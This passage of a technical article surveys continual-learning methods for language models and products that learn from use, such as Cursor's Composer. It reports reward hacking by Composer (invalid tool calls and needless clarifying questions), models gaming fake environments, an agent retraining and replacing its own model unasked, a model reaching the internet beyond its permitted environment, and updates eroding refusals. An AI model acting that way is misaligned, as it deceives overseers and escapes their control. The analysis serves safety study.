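where ℓₜ is the error on token t, T is the length of the text, and Wₜ₋₁ are the weights after the model has learned from the earlier tokens. In other words, training looks for weights that will predict well after they have changed. In a toy model, updates to conventionally trained weights barely helped, but updates to weights prepared in this way worked almost as well as full attention. This also means that testing W₀ in a frozen state would examine a model that users no longer have after the first thousand tokens.

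With three-billion-parameter models, test-time training remained slightly better than full attention at predicting text up to 128,000 tokens long, and it processed texts of that length 2.7 times faster. It was far worse at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passcode in a 128,000-token text, full attention found it 99% of the time and test-time training found it 6% of the time. The updates compress the text and leave out details that seem irrelevant.

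Every sequence in these experiments starts from the same W₀, so nothing the model learns from one document carries over to the next. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" because learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is empty.

But whoever runs the model chooses whether to reset the weights, and the update rule works without a reset. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot learned from a video stream of its workstation, and improved much more when the researchers never reset it. If a developer started each session with the final weights from the last one, changes that would have been temporary would persist, and the model would drift from its original weights.

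In that case, the model's own writing would become part of its permanent training data. The model updates its weights after each thousand or so tokens it writes, just as it does on the user's text. Tandon and colleagues tested this only on 8,000-token continuations of books. A separate language model assigned these continuations higher probability than those written with full attention, and about twenty samples looked reasonable to the researchers. The test was too short to show what would happen over months.

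### Parts that learn at different speeds

Researchers at Google have designed networks in which different parts learn at different speeds. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines the self-updating memory mentioned earlier with attention, which handles recent text, and a third part that stores knowledge about the task and stays fixed after training.

The memory network learns to associate "keys" with "values", roughly what to look for and what to return. Its loss is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², the squared distance between what the memory M returns for key k and the correct value v. A large gradient means that the input was surprising, so the memory changes most when new text doesn't match what it has stored. Two equations set the change for each token:

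Sₜ = μₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S combines the latest surprise with a fading trace of earlier ones, because important information often comes just after a surprising moment. The forgetting rate α lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the memory loses all its old contents. The network sets new values of μ, η and α for each token.

Take a memory with a single weight, M = 0.2, which should return 1 for a key of 1. The gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, so with η = 0.1 and no earlier surprise, S = 0.16. If α = 0.1, the new weight is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.34. If S never exceeded 0.16 and α stayed at 0.1, M could never rise above 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. Forgetting can therefore keep the memory within a range, but the network can set α close to zero, which effectively removes the limit. Forgetting also pulls the weight towards zero, which may not be the state that evaluators tested.

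Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters and report that Titans can handle contexts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, says the results were difficult to reproduce because *Titans* came without code and left several design choices open.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea by describing a model as a set of learning problems, each with its own data and update frequency. An ordinary transformer has only two speeds after training, because attention adjusts to every token and the feed-forward layers never change. The paper's "continuum memory system" adds blocks that update at rates in between. Faster blocks adapt more quickly but forget sooner than slower ones. The system can partly recover what a faster block forgets.

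They combine this memory with a component that learns its own update rule, and call the result Hope. In the two-weight example, a person chose the rule and the step size in advance, but part of Hope learns how to change itself. Knowing the rule at release may therefore not be enough to predict how the model will learn later. They tested Hope on learning a new language, classifying things as new categories arrived, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They call the results promising and present the design as a proof of concept.

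When blocks of a model's weights update at different speeds, part of a change can outlast the session. Suppose one block updates every thousand tokens and another every million. Clearing the fast block at the end of a session removes what it learned recently, but not what the slow block has learned over many sessions. To get the tested model back, a developer would have to restore the slow block too.

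### Changing only a few weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts which weights can change, and selects them anew for each batch of data. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few slots for each token, so it can store different facts in different slots.

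Updating every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i by how specific it is to the new material:

score(i) = (slot i's share of the batch's lookups) × log[(B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. Search engines use the same formula to find words that are typical of one document. A slot that every background batch uses scores 0, because log(1001/1001) = 0. A slot that accounts for 0.5% of the new lookups and appears in nine background batches scores 0.005 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.023. When the model learns single facts, each update changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

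The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with a LoRA adapter, and by 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts just as well. Each method used the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights) that suited it best. This explains part of the gap, but sparse updates also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser. The experiments tested only facts, not skills such as programming.

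*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pre-trained models, so developers don't have to design a model around them from the start. In its experiments, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its ability to solve mathematical word problems, while sparse updates let the model adapt quickly with minimal forgetting.

Each update changes only 500 of the million slots, but the 500 can differ each time, so a thousand updates could change up to half the pool. The background counts stay fixed, so they protect the slots that matter for ordinary web text, but not necessarily those that hold facts the model learned in earlier updates.

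They may not protect refusals either. Requests for help building a weapon are rare in ordinary web text, so if the model used certain slots mainly to refuse them, those slots would look free for new material. A developer could reduce this risk by adding dangerous requests and refusals to the background sample. The choice of sample makes a difference. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more of what it had known before.

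### How far each method lets a model go

| Method | Who chooses the data | What supplies the error | Which weights move | Does the change persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | People choose the documents, and the model writes the training text | The training text, with a reward from questions about the document | A LoRA adapter | Only if the developer keeps it |
| SDFT | People choose the questions and demonstrations, and the model writes the answers | The same model with the demonstration in view | All | Yes |
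| End-to-end test-time training | The user supplies the text, and the model adds its own output | The next token | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks | No, each text starts from W₀ |
| Titans | The text in use | The gap between stored and correct values | The memory network | Typically not, once the memory is empty |
| Hope | The incoming text | Each part's own loss | Blocks that update at different speeds | Longer in the slow blocks |
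| Sparse memory fine-tuning | People choose the facts or documents | The next token | A few hundred to 10,000 memory slots per update | Yes |

How far a model can drift depends mostly on whether its changes persist. A model that returns to W₀ after every text can move only as far as one text takes it. When developers keep the changes, the basic update rules of SEAL, SDFT and sparse memory fine-tuning set no maximum distance from the released model. A LoRA adapter restricts each change to a low-rank matrix, but if a developer merges one adapter after another into the base weights, the combined change can have a higher rank.

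The data and the error signal determine the direction in which the weights change. In most of these experiments, researchers chose chemistry questions, trivia or Wikipedia passages and could check the answers. If the error signal came from users' reactions, as in the CodeBot example, the same method would update the weights without that check.

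## Which systems already learn from use?

Cursor already trains two models in its code editor on users' reactions: Tab, which completes code as people type, and Composer, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks. Most other systems that learn from use are research prototypes. By December 2026, no leading AI developer had announced a released model whose weights change continuously as people use it.

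### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, handling over 400 million requests a day. When the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor turns the programmer's decision to accept or not into a reward.

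Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when it is below, so a model that maximises its reward learns to make suggestions only when p is above that threshold. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

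The update follows a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model took, π(a|s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The update makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

The formula holds only if the current model produced the actions. After an update, all the existing data comes from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and see how they react before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jain mentions no test between an update and its release.

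The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

A company can pursue the same goal without changing the main model. In 2022, a programmer found that Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each situation, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. GitHub, which makes Copilot, has since built its own model for predicting edits and improved it through several separate releases. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source loop closer to Cursor's, which updates the model online using users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. An A/B test,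 which gives different users different versions, then determines whether the new model goes into production. Because this test comes after the online training, the users who supply the feedback have already used the intermediate versions.

### Composer, every five hours

Cursor extended the method to Composer in March 2026. Coding agents usually learn in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, gave a second reason to train on real sessions in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward in the fake one. Training on real sessions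 removes both problems, but it means putting each experimental version in front of customers.

Each cycle of Cursor's training starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond, and a data pipeline turns their responses into rewards. Cursor uses these rewards to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the updated model for significant declines from the previous version, using a set of tests that includes CursorBench, its own benchmark of programming tasks. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours.

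The speed serves the same purpose as it did for Tab. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so with a short cycle, all or nearly all of the training data comes from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy even then, so each update needs a very large batch. Data from older checkpoints would make training harder still and make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

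Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. It published no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two results measure the sort of reaction that the training loop is designed to reward. They are good evidence that live training changed the model as intended, but weaker evidence that its code improved in ways users don't notice at once, such as security or ease of maintenance.

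Composer's live updates do not accumulate forever, because each new base model replaces whatever drift built up in the last one. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained Kimi further on code, then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own tools. Composer 2 therefore didn't inherit its weights from Composer 1.5, although what Cursor learned from running the earlier model may well have influenced its training. Cursor changes base models to get a stronger model, and the five-hour update loop doesn't require it to do so.

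### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

At least twice, Composer learned to score well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, a problem known as reward hacking.

Cursor's model Composer completes tasks by calling tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized.

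On a hard task, the model could score higher by making a broken call than by making an honest attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. The model could learn to make broken calls without being rewarded for them. Penalties on hard tasks made valid calls less likely, which made other actions, including broken calls, more likely, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

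In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise because Cursor wants the agent to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. A quirk in the reward meant that this incentive never reversed, however many questions the agent asked. Tab's reward, by contrast, favours showing a suggestion over showing nothing once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Without intervention, Composer's rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

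Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function until the editing rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't say that the pre-release tests caught it. Those tests could have missed it because a model that asks more questions can still solve benchmark problems, and comparing it with the checkpoint from five hours earlier would show only a small part of a gradual decline.

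They argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and object when it goes badly, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report." This is persuasive for broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy people, but it doesn't cover behaviour that users like and would be better off without. For example, a programmer who is pleased that the agent skipped a tedious security check won't complain about it.

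Cursor plans for its agents to work for hours unattended, so users will respond less often but will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work, each of which would learn from its own users.

### Learning from what users say next

Cursor has enough users to average out a noisy reward. A personal assistant may have only one user, so it has to learn more from each reaction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system designed for this, built around OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The model runs on a server that answers requests and trains it on the conversations at the same time.

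The system learns from whatever follows each action, such as the user's next message or the output of a program. A second model, the judge, reads the action and what followed, and extracts two signals. The evaluative signal is a verdict of +1, −1 or 0, decided by a majority of several votes. A repeated question, for instance, suggests that the user is dissatisfied. The directive signal is advice. When a user writes "you should have checked the file first," the judge turns the message into a short hint. As in SDFT, the model then acts as its own teacher, with the hint in its prompt.

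The training loss adds the two together:

L = w₁ · L(verdict) + w₂ · L(hint)

Both multipliers are 1 by default. Every judged turn has a verdict, but each verdict is only one number. A hint provides information about every token of the answer, but many replies, such as "thanks, looks good," contain nothing to turn into a hint.

A bad hint can make the teacher's answers so unlike the student's that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues collect several candidate hints and choose the one that makes the teacher's likeliest next tokens match the student's most closely. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, fitting users' preferences took about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way and 16.1 with hints chosen at random. They also cap the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the teacher gives a token a thousand times the probability that the student does, a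 cap of 1 reduces that ratio to about 2.7.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B simulated three users who gave OpenClaw tasks based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, without bold text, numbered lists or boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments, with phrases such as "well done!" The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model whose weights changed after every 16 samples. The first message of each session didn't mention the user's preference. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

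| Method | All three users train one model | Each user trains a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (text memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (text memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either alone. How weight updates compared with text memory depended on whether users shared a model. When all three users trained one model, changing the weights saved about four sessions over text memory. When each trained a separate model, it saved almost nothing on average, and the student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Memory systems add text that the model must process with every later request, while changed weights do not. But these results give a single user little reason to prefer weight updates over text memory.

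Wang and colleagues suspect that joint training helped because the three goals are related. The goals also applied to different tasks, so they seldom conflicted. Two teachers who wanted opposite styles of comment would be a harder test. The preferences were also simple, with checks for particular phrases or a minimum length. The number of sessions doesn't show whether the mathematics stayed correct.

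The student wanted help that would hide the use of AI, and the agent learned to provide it. The judge scored the reply by the user's reaction, so the reward did not account for a school's objections.

### Learning to resist attacks

Feedback from use can also make a model stricter. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service," presents a research prototype from June 2026. A company would connect its agent to the system through an ordinary chat interface, and the system would train a LoRA adapter on the agent's conversations in the background. Each training step took 5 to 10 seconds, and the server loaded the new adapter without stopping.

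The test used 100 scenarios from IH-Challenge, a collection of adversarial prompts. In each one, a defending model is given several complex rules, and an attacker writes messages meant to make it break one. The attacker was another language model, which had up to three attempts and received feedback after each, so its attacks adapted as the defender improved. A program checked whether the defender had followed the rules and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. Before any learning, Qwen3-8B kept to its rules in 54.3% of cases against an attacker with one attempt, and in 27.2% against an attacker with three.

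The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved and tested a checkpoint after each group.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples kept in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (reward only) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (reward only) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
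| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The final figures overstate how well every method that changed the weights performs on new attacks, because by then the model had trained on all five groups. The first column is a better measure, and there SDPO still succeeded more than twice as often as the model with examples in its prompt. SDPO had an advantage because its teacher received written feedback on what had gone wrong, while the other two weight-changing methods received only the 1 or 0.

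The prompt-based method also received written feedback, but as a raw log. The researchers added each record to the prompt until it reached 20,000 tokens, then dropped the oldest records. A well-edited list of lessons, like the ACE playbook in the experiments by Harrington and colleagues, might have done better. The tests measured only whether the model kept its rules, not whether it had become less useful to honest customers, which a company would also want to know.

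CLaaS has so few scenarios that it has to reuse each conversation for many updates. Cursor can avoid this because it collects billions of tokens per cycle. REINFORCE++ reached a final success rate of 31.2% when each example was kept for one update and 43.9% when it was kept for up to 25. At 50, training collapsed because the examples came from a model too different from the one learning from them. SDPO got its best result at 50.

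Fallah and colleagues had to tune this limit and the learning rate by hand. When the learning rate was too high, the model collapsed within 20 to 40 scenarios. Their evaluations would reveal such a collapse, but CLaaS loads new adapters into the live server without requiring the model to pass a test first.

The five systems differ in whose reactions they learn from and in what happens before users get an update.

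| System | Status | Source of feedback | Pace of updates | Test before users get an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Commercial product | Real users | Every 1.5–2 hours in 2025 | None described |
| Cursor Composer | Commercial product | Real users | As often as every five hours | Yes, CursorBench and other tests |
| RLinf's coding agent | Open-source framework | Users who accept or reject suggestions | During online training | Only before full production |
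| OpenClaw-RL | Open-source research system | Simulated users in the preference experiments | Every 16 samples | None described |
| CLaaS | Research prototype | Simulated attacker and an automatic grader | Steps of 5–10 seconds in the background | None described |

Composer is the strongest evidence that learning from real use works in a product, but there is more information about how the two research systems' methods work. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that combines real users, a full account of the reward and a record of the model's behaviour over months.

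### What the largest developers have announced

Google has published the most detailed plan for moving a model's experience into its weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) builds on the idea from *Nested Learning* that some parts of a network should change more slowly than others. Google Research presented the work to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* in October 2026.

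In the "wake" phase, the model takes in new material and holds it in fast, short-term components. In the "sleep" phase, it stops taking input. It activates small, previously unused sets of weights in its slower parts and distils the short-term memories into them, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. It then resets the short-term components. After that, it "dreams" by generating practice material that mixes knowledge from different fields, filtering it, and fine-tuning on what remains.

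Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) reports that a model with a "sleep" phase learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in sequence with almost no loss on the earlier ones. In tests of learning facts from documents, not from conversations with users, it beat both ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier method based on self-editing. The experiments used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, not Google's Gemini. The developers did not say how much computing a sleep phase needs and gave no plan for a product. Search Engine Journal still expects Google to ship parts of the design, as it has done with earlier research, unless each sleep phase needs about as much computing as a training run.

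Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming," but for a process that changes only text. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes research the company published on 6 November. Between sessions, a Claude model reviews, corrects and reorganises its notes.

The researchers tested this in the video game *Pokémon Red*. In one run, Claude's notes placed a building on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so each time Claude left the building it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then let the model compare its notes with the exact log of the session. It found the mistake, corrected the note, and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

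Note quality can differ greatly between models. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. According to Qubit, Anthropic's explanation is that Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model overall, so better notes can't account for the whole difference. Still, the example supports the view that better record-keeping may provide some of what people want from continual learning.

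OpenAI's recent changes concern training before release. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* (2026) reports that the company now trains all its frontier models in an isolated environment, where they practise on a stored copy of the web. Training resumed there on 1 October, after a model had reached the internet from outside the permitted environment on 20 September. OpenAI could still copy users' conversations into such an environment, but a loop like Cursor's would also have to release a new checkpoint to the public every few hours.

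### Retraining as a service

Smaller companies are starting to sell the ability to learn from use. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers choose an open model, connect Trajectory's platform to their own software, and collect data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing businesses. Competitors include Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute.

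If such services spread, continual learning could become common without any frontier developer deciding to adopt it. Each customer, not the original developer, would then be responsible for testing its retrained model. Trajectory's founders acknowledge that their approach resembles recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, but they say that keeping people in control of the training makes it much safer. That control needs deliberate protection. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent assigned routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own underlying model without being told to.

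## How far can repeated updates carry a model?

The basic gradient update doesn't limit how far a model can move from the tested checkpoint. The distance depends on whether the updates keep pushing in the same direction and whether other forces pull against them. Researchers have found several such forces in real networks, but most don't pull the model back toward the tested checkpoint.

### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

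A model's weights can change a lot while its behaviour stays the same, or change slightly and alter its behaviour a lot. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another will multiply every input by six whether the weights are (1, 6) or (6, 1), although the two settings are about 7.1 apart. Moving from (1, 6) to (2, 6) covers a distance of only 1 but doubles every output.

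Large networks have far more of this freedom. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that many settings of the weights give the same performance. They therefore expect that a large network can usually find a solution to a new task that is close to its solution to an old one.

Counting how many weights changed can also mislead. Earlier researchers had reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a network, while supervised fine-tuning alters nearly all of it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that rounding caused this difference in their own experiments. They had stored the weights in a format with few digits, which rounded away the smallest updates. When they used a more precise format, the difference disappeared and the models performed the same as before.

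Measures of behaviour can miss drift because they depend on the prompts used. For example, if a model's answers to medical questions change substantially but its answers to programming questions stay the same, an average over programming prompts will show no drift.

### Why a limit on each update is not enough

Many training methods limit how much one round can change a model's outputs. PPO, one of the methods in the CLaaS experiments, divides each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the previous one. It clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move further in that round (Chen, Sun and colleagues, *Beyond Static Models*, 2026). But the next round starts from the new model. With ε = 0.2, an answer that lost a fifth of its probability in every round would have about 1% of its original probability after 20 rounds.

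A limit on KL divergence has the same weakness. Suppose a developer lets each update change the output distribution by at most 0.001 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. KL divergences from successive updates don't simply add up, so the calculation needs another measure. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

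TV ≤ √(KL/2) = √(0.001/2) ≈ 0.022

If the model refuses a certain request 95% of the time, one update can therefore lower that rate to no less than about 92.8%. The total variation after n updates is at most the sum of the separate steps, or about 0.022n. Total variation can never exceed 1, because no probability can change by more than that, so the bound rules nothing out once the sum passes 1. This happens after 45 updates, or about nine days at one update every five hours.

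The guarantee lapses, but the model may not have drifted, because later updates may cancel earlier ones. Still, the bound is not wildly pessimistic. If every update used its whole allowance to make one refusal less likely, the refusal rate could fall from 99% to 1% in about 60 updates, or under two weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to the individual prompt, but developers usually average the divergence over many prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request, an average of 0.001 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on that prompt, which is enough for a single update to cut the refusal rate from 99% to below 0.01%.

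It also matters whether the limit applies to a whole answer or to each token. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use Pinsker's inequality to limit how much an update can harm performance on an earlier task:

|η_old − η_new| ≤ B √(H·D/2)

Here η_old and η_new are the average rewards on that task before and after the update, B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task. With D = 0.001 and answers of up to 500 tokens, one update could lower the average reward by half its range. With answers of up to 2,000 tokens, the bound places no useful limit on the drop, even after the first update.

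### Noise, a steady push and an anchor

A one-dimensional model shows what determines the total distance. Let x(t) be the model's position along some direction after t updates, with the tested checkpoint at zero:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) + m + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The push m is the same at every update. The anchor k is the fraction of the distance from zero that each update removes.

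| | No anchor (k = 0), after 10,000 updates | Anchor at the tested model (k = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone (m = 0) | Typical distance of 100 | Settles at a typical distance of about 7 |
| Steady push (m = 0.1) | Average position of 1,000 | Settles around an average position of 10 |

Random steps partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of their number, and 10,000 steps cover √10,000 = 100. A steady push of 0.1 per update adds up to 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. With the anchor, the average position levels off at m/k = 10, where the pull back equals the push forward. The noise spreads the position around that point by 1/√(2k − k²) ≈ 7.

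In any one update, the push is a tenth of the typical noise, so someone comparing two successive checkpoints would probably miss it. After 100 updates, the push has moved the model as far as the noise has, and after that it moves the model farther than the noise does. Composer's growing habit of asking questions instead of editing code is a real example of such a push.

The position of the anchor matters as much as its strength. Suppose the anchor in the toy model moves 2% of the way towards the model at each update, much as the teacher in SDFT follows the student. With k = 0.01, the push then carries the model to about 667 after 10,000 updates, and noise alone carries it to about 67. Both distances are a third smaller than they would be with no anchor, but they keep growing.

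Real training is more complicated, because the push usually changes as the model learns. On one fixed task, the push fades and the weights settle, as they did in the example of estimating programming hours. The task then acts as an anchor, but it holds the weights near the task's solution instead of the tested checkpoint. In deployment the tasks keep changing, so that solution moves too. No one knows realistic values of k and m for a product like Composer.

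### Catastrophic forgetting and two ways to reduce it

The best-documented kind of drift in behaviour is catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated it with pictures of handwritten digits. For each new task they shuffled the pixels of every picture in one fixed way, so each task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. They trained a network on one task after another, without showing it the earlier pictures again.

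With ordinary gradient descent, errors on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began, and kept rising as it continued. Without the old data, the loss no longer penalizes errors on the first task, so the weights that task needs change to fit the second.

The obvious remedy is to penalise every weight equally for moving. This preserved more of the first task, but the network could no longer learn the second one properly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds some weights more tightly than others:

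L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs on the old task respond to a small change in weight i. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows fastest for the weights that matter most to the old task.

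In the programming example, the model had to raise its estimate for a new job from one hour to two while keeping its correct estimate of one hour for an old job. If the penalty is five times the squared distance moved for either weight, training stops at an estimate of 1.5 hours for the new job, and the old job's estimate still rises to 1.2 hours. Under EWC, the weight for bugs has a Fisher value of zero because the old job had no bugs. Training can therefore change that weight alone, with the same result as freezing the weight for files, and both estimates are right.

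Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. They scored each game from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it never learned to play more than one at a time, and its total stayed below 1. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on two sets of digit tasks that models trained with EWC forget much less than models trained plainly, and learn new tasks slightly less efficiently.

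EWC therefore reduces how far a model's weights move, but only in directions that matter to the tasks it protects. Somebody has to choose those tasks and measure the Fisher values before the model trains on new data. A behaviour those tasks don't cover may go unprotected, as may one missing from the background sample in sparse memory fine-tuning.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so mistakes on them still add to the loss. It constrains the model's behaviour directly and allows the weights to change in any way that fits both sets of examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored memories would grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Chen and colleagues add that keeping old examples raises privacy problems, which would be acute if the examples were users' conversations. A second model can generate imitations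 of old examples so that the originals don't have to be kept.

Developers may need to replay only a small share of old examples. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-family models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens in each. Both replay and gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with old and new examples at once, made learning more stable and prevented forgetting. Replaying a small share of old examples was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but replaying a large share was a worse use.

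Another possibility is to make the updates more precise. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (Chan) describes tests of whether a model that can tell from its context which task it is doing can confine its weight changes to that task.

### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old skills, a network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

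On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple patterns, or below it. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added new classes of picture five at a time until there were 100. The continually trained network at first beat one trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

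The most severe case was a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with PPO. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Over the same period, the network's weights grew steadily and most of its units came to a point where they hardly ever became active.

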